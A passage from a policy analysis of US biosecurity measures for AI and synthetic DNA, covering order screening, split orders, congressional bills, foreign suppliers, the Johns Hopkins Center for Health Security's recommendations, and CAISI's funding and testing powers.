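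This is much closer to a working safeguard than self-attestation was. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report on *Science* magazine's coverage. He also warned that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". In April 2025 the Center had suggested that Congress fund NIST to develop a screening standard.

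Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at the Center, objected that the benchtop rules apply only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy back old ones but doesn't require it, so many machines without screening will stay in use. She also pointed out that scientists can alter existing DNA without synthesizing it from scratch. This weakens the claim that every dangerous design must pass through a DNA supplier, though the claim is stronger for an agent that exists only as a computer file. Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against natural outbreaks too.

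### A database for split orders

A customer can split an order among several companies. Each company then sees only a fragment, which may look harmless, and can't tell what the others have sold. The Framework's second stage covered split orders only when one supplier received all the pieces.

The AI Action Plan told OSTP to bring government and industry together to develop a way for suppliers to share data. Its stated purpose was to identify fraudulent or malicious customers. Hopkins read this as an opening to tackle split orders too, and proposed a database run by a third party:

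- NIST would designate a government body or an outside organization to run it, and could accredit the operator's privacy and cybersecurity practices.
- Suppliers and machine manufacturers would send in reports of possible split orders and other suspicious behavior, which the operator would analyze.
- Suppliers would have no direct access to the database and could not inspect a customer's orders from other companies.

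The last rule matters commercially, because a drug company's DNA orders can reveal what it is working on. A single operator would also spare suppliers from having to set up exchanges with one another. Hopkins expected that Congress would have to provide the money.

The proposal leaves open how much data suppliers would send. If they report only orders that already look suspicious, the operator will miss fragments that seem harmless to every supplier, which are the hardest part of the problem. If they report every order, the operator can look for dangerous combinations, but it will hold a record of much of the industry's research, which spies and competitors would want to steal. Cryptographic methods might let the operator compare orders without reading them, but Hopkins did not specify one.

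The new policy does not seem to have solved the problem. Its reporting requirements apply to flagged orders, and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology told *Science* that someone could still split an order among suppliers.

### Private buyers and the bills in Congress

A condition on federal funding does not bind a company or individual that takes no federal money. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2025), a one-page brief for Congress, estimated that 75% of life sciences research is federally funded. It called the rest a "remaining 25% risk gap" and suggested that Congress extend the Framework to all buyers.

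That figure probably understates the gap. It measures research, and the risk from private buyers need not be proportional to the amount of research they do. Someone planning an attack is unlikely to depend on a federal grant and has good reason to avoid suppliers that screen orders. Most of the public benefit therefore has to come indirectly, from suppliers that screen all their customers because some receive federal money. Esvelt hopes the new policy will have this effect. NTI notes that nothing requires suppliers to screen everyone, and that those with only private customers have little reason to bear the cost.

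Executive Order 14292 had sought to close this gap, but the 2026 policy only encourages screening of all orders. Congress has several bills before it:

- The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act (H.R. 3029), introduced in April 2025, directs NIST to develop technical standards. It would support screening but not make it mandatory.
- The Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741), which Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2026, would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that it provides for audits and adversarial testing.
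- H.R. 10197, a bipartisan House bill on the security of DNA synthesis, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee after its introduction on August 31, 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

Legislators have also introduced screening bills in New York and California. Much of the industry supports screening legislation, which is unusual for a proposed regulation. Major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation for the whole US market, perhaps because it would also apply to competitors that don't screen. In June 2026, researchers, technologists and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and recordkeeping in GEN's *Open Letter* (2026).

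The Center supports requiring all suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) of the Center call the Cotton–Klobuchar bill the most promising development in Congress, though this is not a formal endorsement by the Center. They also worry that large companies could use regulation to shut out small ones, which have less capacity to comply. They propose public NIST standards and a competitive market in screening services, so that small suppliers can buy screening instead of building their own systems.

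NTI wants Congress to merge the Senate bill and H.R. 10197 and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. NTI's proposal is more specific than the Center's brief. Under it, the Commerce Department would write binding rules within a year of enactment and review them every two years. The rules would also cover American suppliers' sales to foreign customers.

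### Suppliers abroad

Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* that few of the more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have publicly identifiable screening. Some of the others may screen without saying so. The US policy affects foreign suppliers only if they want to sell to federally funded researchers.

Mehta and Hopkins are fairly optimistic about this kind of pressure. They estimate that the US buys 30–40% of the world's synthetic DNA, and argue that a rule covering the whole US market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell there. Large Chinese suppliers such as BGI already belong to the industry consortium and attest that they screen orders.

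NTI is more cautious about the present policy. It thinks the policy can narrow the difference between careful and careless suppliers but not remove it. This seems right, and even a rule for the whole US market would miss suppliers that sell only elsewhere, so other governments would have to cover those. Britain's guidance is voluntary, but in December 2025 the European Commission proposed mandatory screening, with fines of up to 5% of a company's global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the proposal to be adopted in 2027.

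### Sequences that are on no list

The first stage of the Framework identified a dangerous sequence by its closest match among regulated pathogens and toxins. AI tools can design a protein that does the same job as a natural one but has a noticeably different sequence. Mehta and Hopkins warn that policies based on lists may quickly become obsolete as these tools improve.

They propose testing whether screening tools can recognize what a sequence does. NIST has worked on such tests for several years, with results that Mehta and Hopkins call encouraging. NTI wants Congress to authorize NIST to test the tools specifically against AI-designed sequences. But the Center told AISI in December 2024 that a tester may be unable to judge from a sequence alone whether a design is dangerous, and a supplier's software faces the same difficulty.

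Customer checks help here because a supplier can verify who is buying without understanding the sequence. They would do little to stop a trusted scientist with bad intentions, or one who doesn't realize a design is dangerous. The Center's original argument still holds in those cases, and someone has to examine the AI model before the order reaches a supplier.

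## The AI Action Plan and the Center's requests to Congress

In January 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan that would sustain American dominance in AI. The White House invited suggestions, and the Center replied on March 15. Besides keeping the rules on DNA screening, Hopkins and colleagues asked for three things:

- AISI "or its equivalent" should be the government's hub for biosecurity evaluations. It should first develop ways to test models and then turn them into standards.
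- The government should invest in biological data and in computing for researchers.
- It should also pay for education and training that combine AI with biology.

The Center gave the first request the most space. AISI already had many of the government's AI experts in one place, and companies kept telling the Center that they wanted officials to say which biological risks mattered most. Without that guidance, a cautious company might run dozens of expensive tests. AISI could also certify outside evaluators, so it would not have to test every model itself.

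Hopkins and colleagues suggested Congress pass an updated Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have made AISI permanent in law. They said the earlier version authorized $500,000 to $1.25 million a year, which is very little for a national testing hub.

The Center based its request for data and computing on its review of how AI could help detect outbreaks and develop vaccines. Shortages of data and computing were among the main obstacles. Artificial data may not make up for the shortage of real data, because researchers often have to check it with experiments that last months or years. The Center backed the CREATE AI Act, a bill to make the National AI Research Resource permanent. The resource gives researchers access to computing and data. The Center also asked officials to be careful with datasets that could help someone design a pathogen.

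### Do safety standards enlarge markets?

The March submission makes a commercial argument for safety. Hopkins and colleagues wrote that outside testing would make customers trust AI more, and that trust expands markets. Their main example was the market lead of American DNA suppliers that screen orders, and they saw the same pattern in pharmaceuticals, medical devices and cybersecurity.

The evidence for this is poor. Much of it comes from market-research firms and vendors, whose pages mostly describe the size of a market rather than the effect of standards on it. The law requires drug companies to test their products, so there are no untested rivals to compare them with. Pharmaceuticals do show that an industry can be very profitable under strict rules. That is a useful reply to anyone who thinks regulation would ruin AI, but it is a weaker claim than the Center's.

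The analogy is also flawed because testing a drug benefits the patient who takes it. A laboratory that buys from a careful DNA supplier gets the same DNA, perhaps with more paperwork, and the benefit goes to everyone else. Biosecurity tests of AI models also don't make a chatbot any better at the work its customers pay for. Hopkins and colleagues reply that a biological attack could destroy public trust in American AI. But careful companies would suffer from that too, so each company has some reason to let its competitors pay for the testing. This is a good argument for a rule that applies to all of them.

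Seven months later, the Center told the White House in *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025) that the status quo "penalizes responsible actors who invest in safety", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the market already rewards them. The two positions are compatible if the government creates the demand, for instance by buying only from certified companies, and the March submission mentions procurement rules. But then the companies that sell the tests would benefit most clearly.

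### What changed after 2024

The Center's advice had been quite different in April 2024, when it responded to the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress set up to study biotechnology and defense. Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues (2024) wrote *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* for the Center, the Federation of American Scientists, NTI|bio and the Scowcroft Institute. They wanted a law requiring developers to test models with significant dual-use risks. An agency would audit the models and report to Congress on any further powers it needed. They wrote that it was unclear at the time whether any agency could audit a model or do anything about one it found dangerous.

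The commission had also proposed studying how the United States compared with its rivals. The four organizations thought this useful but said that oversight should not be "primarily calibrated" by such comparisons, because its main purpose was to protect the public.

By March 2025 the Center was presenting its advice as a way to strengthen American dominance. It agreed that the government should avoid excessive regulation, and it no longer asked for mandatory tests. In 2024 it had also asked for more green cards for people with doctorates in science and technology. Now it proposed "slashing red tape" to recruit the world's best minds and did not mention green cards.

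Some of these changes reflect the audience. The White House had asked how to sustain American dominance and had just revoked the previous president's AI order. A commission drafting recommendations for Congress was a much more natural place to ask for new laws. The Center's priorities barely changed. It still put pandemics first and still wanted DNA screening, trained experts and care with sensitive data. In August 2025 it reused some of its 2024 text on automated laboratories almost word for word. The larger changes were in the reasons it gave and in how much it asked the government to require.

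The Center also described the danger differently to different parts of the government. Hopkins and colleagues told the White House that frontier models did not yet have capabilities that could lead to high-consequence biological harm. On the same day, the Center sent AISI its warning about existing LLMs and extinct pathogens. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, but an official who read only the first would have been less worried.

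### The plan of July 2025

The AI Action Plan came out in July, and the Center published a guide to the plan's biosecurity provisions in August. The Center welcomed most of the provisions and recommended many steps for the government to take when carrying them out. The table draws on this guide.

| Subject | In the plan | What Hopkins wanted as well |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | CAISI leads evaluations of frontier models for national security risks | Pandemic-level risks first |
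| Staff | Agencies recruit leading AI researchers | Recruits who know both AI and biology |
| Automated laboratories | Federal investment in laboratories that scientists can use remotely | Checks on users and samples, and records of experiments |
| Theft | Agencies help developers guard against hackers and insiders | CAISI guidance on securing the weights of dangerous biological models |
| Exports | Diplomacy to align allies' export controls | Narrow controls on the riskiest biological datasets and model weights |
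| Open models | Wider use by small and medium-sized businesses | Data standards before any push for open biological models |
| Genomes | A possible program to sequence life on federal lands | Exemptions or secure storage for potential pandemic pathogens |

She argued for putting pandemics first partly because CAISI had limited money. Frontier companies already run many complicated biosecurity tests, and she feared that CAISI would copy them and spend its money on less serious risks.

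The Center asked for checks on automated laboratories, which let people run experiments with less skill. Customers mail in their samples, and the Center noted that operators have few ways to verify what the samples contain. Like a DNA supplier, such a laboratory could therefore help turn a design into a real organism. The AI Action Plan offered investment in these laboratories without the checks the Center wanted.

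Export controls would probably achieve less. The Biden administration issued the first controls on model weights, and the Trump administration rescinded them. New controls could help with a model that its developer keeps private, but not with the many biological models that anyone in the world can already download.

Hopkins described several provisions as main recommendations of the Center, but her guide also shows that some had other origins. The provision on testing frontier models followed the announcement of CAISI in June and resembled part of a national security memorandum from the Biden administration. Executive Order 14110 had already included test facilities for AI. The Center may have helped keep these ideas in consideration under a new president, but officials did not need its submission to think of them.

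### Research priorities and liability

Between the submission and the plan, the Center also commented on the federal strategy for AI research. Hopkins and Inglesby (2025), in *Response to Request for Information*, asked the government to address shortages of computing, data, skilled people and capital. They suggested that it invest in start-ups and keep some of the returns, as the intelligence agencies' venture fund In-Q-Tel does. They also wanted safety and security restrictions to focus narrowly on national security threats, so that American research could compete with foreign programs. They said that China took a similar approach but cited no source for this. The Center's shift toward competitiveness was greatest in this response, although Hopkins and Inglesby also supported the existing strategy's broader goals.

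In the autumn, OSTP asked which regulations were holding AI back. The Center argued in its October filing that one obstacle was uncertainty about who is liable if an AI model helps someone cause biological harm. A law known as Section 230 protects websites from liability for what their users post, but it may not protect a company whose model writes the harmful text, as Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested during a Supreme Court hearing in 2023. Large developers can at least point to the tests they run, but smaller ones may be unable to afford the same tests, and a court could hold that against them.

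Hopkins and colleagues proposed a system with several steps:

1. CAISI writes biosecurity standards after consulting the public.
2. NIST's laboratory accreditation program approves outside evaluators.
3. The evaluators certify companies that meet the standards.
4. If someone sues a certified company, it can use the certificate as evidence that it took proper care.

The Center also wanted Congress to override a narrow set of state AI laws on national security matters such as biosecurity. California legislators had proposed that private bodies certify developers, and the Center objected that companies would shop around for the least demanding one. The Center's own proposal avoids this problem because every evaluator would apply the same federal standards. It would also reduce the workload of CAISI, which tested models in house and could not handle a large number of them.

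The protection may be weaker than the Center implied when it wrote that certificates would "effectively shield" companies. American courts usually treat compliance with a standard as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury can still find the company negligent. A safe harbor would probably require a statute. Liability is also a limited deterrent because a pandemic would cause far more damage than any company could pay for. If Congress overrode state biosecurity laws while certification remained voluntary, a developer that skipped certification could face lawsuits but no binding safety rule.

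In the US Chamber of Commerce's response to the same request, Richards (2025) also complained about unclear liability and conflicting state laws, but he wanted a federal strategy that overrides state AI laws much more broadly, with exceptions such as insurance. He counted more than 1,100 state bills in 2025. His main example was a Colorado law, dealing largely with discrimination, that one report said could eliminate up to 40,000 jobs in the state. Even if that estimate is right, we can't infer much from it about the cost of a biosecurity rule for a handful of developers.

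Richards did not discuss biological risk, but some of his requests would affect it. He asked OSTP to revise NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and to end the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the Biden administration in September 2023. Those commitments included testing for biosecurity risks. The Center wanted to build federal standards on such commitments, while the Chamber would have ended them without proposing a replacement for the biosecurity testing.

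### What Pannu asked Congress to do

The Center's one-page briefing sheet for legislators, *Artificial Intelligence and Biotechnology (AIxBio)*, proposes a narrow law with three elements: standards for biosecurity evaluations, an extension of federal dual-use research oversight to computer-based work and private companies, and a process for deciding which datasets need managed access. In the sheet, which is undated, the Center calls present risks low.

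Pannu (2025), in *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, gave Congress a more detailed list. She testified to a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on December 17, speaking for herself and not for the university, and recommended that Congress:

- give CAISI the authority to define the narrow group of biological AI models that pose risks to society;
- give it the resources to track LLMs, AI agents and laboratory robots;
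- have OSTP create a framework for controlling access to sensitive biological data;
- make sure that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) covers AI-designed agents and toxins when it revises its biosafety rules;
- pass a law on gene synthesis.

CAISI would use its new authority to define capabilities of concern and revise the list at least every six months. It would also develop methods for evaluating biological models before development and before release. The results would lead to standards for reducing risk. Pannu gave the example of a future general-purpose model for designing working viruses, which might justify a requirement to keep its code or weights private.

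Pannu did not explicitly ask Congress to let CAISI demand access to a model or block its release, and she did not say who would enforce a requirement to keep weights private. The joint response of April 2024 had gone further by asking for mandatory tests and government audits.

She made a strong case that biological models need more attention. CAISI was already testing LLMs with the companies that make them, but had not done the same for biological models. Developers often released more capable biological models without even basic safety assessments, which she said would be unacceptable elsewhere in the life sciences.

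Pannu wanted NIH to specify when a biosafety expert must review a genetic design proposed by an AI model. The existing guidelines base safety precautions on the genetic changes a scientist chooses to make, but a model can draw on anything in its training data to propose a design that no person chose. This looks like one of her easier recommendations to carry out, because NIH was already rewriting its rules and can make them a condition of its grants.

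Distinguishing biological models from other models has become harder since Pannu testified. In August, Owens (2026) reported in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that Anthropic's Claude had designed protein binders, molecules that attach to a chosen protein, for 14 targets. Anthropic withheld protein design from general users of its most capable model. Claude is a general-purpose model, so an authority limited to models trained mainly on biological data might not cover it. For LLMs, Pannu had asked for resources rather than new authority.

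In 2026, people at the Center published papers that again discussed data controls, early review of models and DNA screening, but the Center's *AIxBio* page lists no new policy filing.

### CAISI's money and powers in 2026

Congress has provided more money for CAISI, at least on paper, than the bill the Center cited in 2025 proposed. It appropriated up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill to write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032, 16 times the highest annual figure in the Center's March submission. The authorization would only permit spending, and Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

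The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called $20 million "insufficient" for the work CAISI would have to do. He offered an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts CAISI could hire. The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill to fund CAISI's parent department for fiscal 2027, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), was still a committee draft on November 12, six weeks into that fiscal year.

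Several proposals would go beyond money:

- Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan released a draft in June that would override many state AI laws for three years. It would also require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected it within hours, and a safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said it did too little about advanced AI.
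- A House bill from July would let the government restrict or shut down risky models. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, reported that it followed a cyber incident, so biology was not the immediate reason for it.
- Senator Maria Cantwell published a framework in October under which NIST would set standards for frontier models, and government and outside testers would check them continuously. It has no legislative text yet.

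Cantwell's framework is the closest of these to what the Center wanted in 2024. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) contrasts it with the voluntary approach that the White House and some Republicans prefer. Earlier that year, Cantwell cosponsored S. 3952, which would write CAISI into law but have it develop only voluntary testing standards.

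A committee aide suggested that tests related to biological weapons might need national security expertise, while outside testers could examine problems such as deception by AI agents. In its October filing, the Center proposed that accredited outsiders do biosecurity testing. Outsiders could perhaps run routine tests while the government handles anything that involves classified knowledge.

Congress may move away from the Center's proposal on liability. On the day Cantwell published her framework, a House Democrat released a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. But easier lawsuits would give companies more reason to want the certificates the Center proposed.

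### Should the rules be binding?

Mandatory testing would only be useful if the tests were good, and Pannu told Congress that there was no comprehensive shared understanding of which biological capabilities are dangerous or how to evaluate them. If legislators required testing now, developers might spend a lot of money on results that mean little, and university laboratories would struggle most to afford it. American rules would also not cover foreign developers or models that are already public.

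There may be other ways to reduce the risk. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND report that Owens describes, said in August 2026 that most dangerous thresholds had not yet been crossed. Her team proposed nine measures, including public health preparedness, which could deter attackers by making an attack less likely to succeed. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) likewise sets out a strategy that includes detection, attribution and response as well as prevention.

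The case for binding rules is that voluntary ones leave the most important decisions to developers. When Pannu testified, no federal law required companies to give CAISI their safety test results. A company under commercial pressure can test less, and the developers who worry Pannu most do not test at all. Preparedness helps after an outbreak begins, but it cannot undo the publication of a model.

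The lack of good tests is a reason to keep pass marks out of a statute, but a much weaker reason to let developers release the riskiest models without telling anyone. Congress could require those developers to notify CAISI before release and let it examine the model, while leaving the technical standards to be worked out over time. If Hopkins is right that very few biological models are that risky, the burden on science should be small.

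Such a duty would work only if CAISI could complete the tests quickly. The Center warned in October 2025 that waiting for government tests, which were then voluntary, could delay product launches. If Congress makes the tests compulsory without paying for more staff, the delays will get worse, and developers will have good reason to complain.
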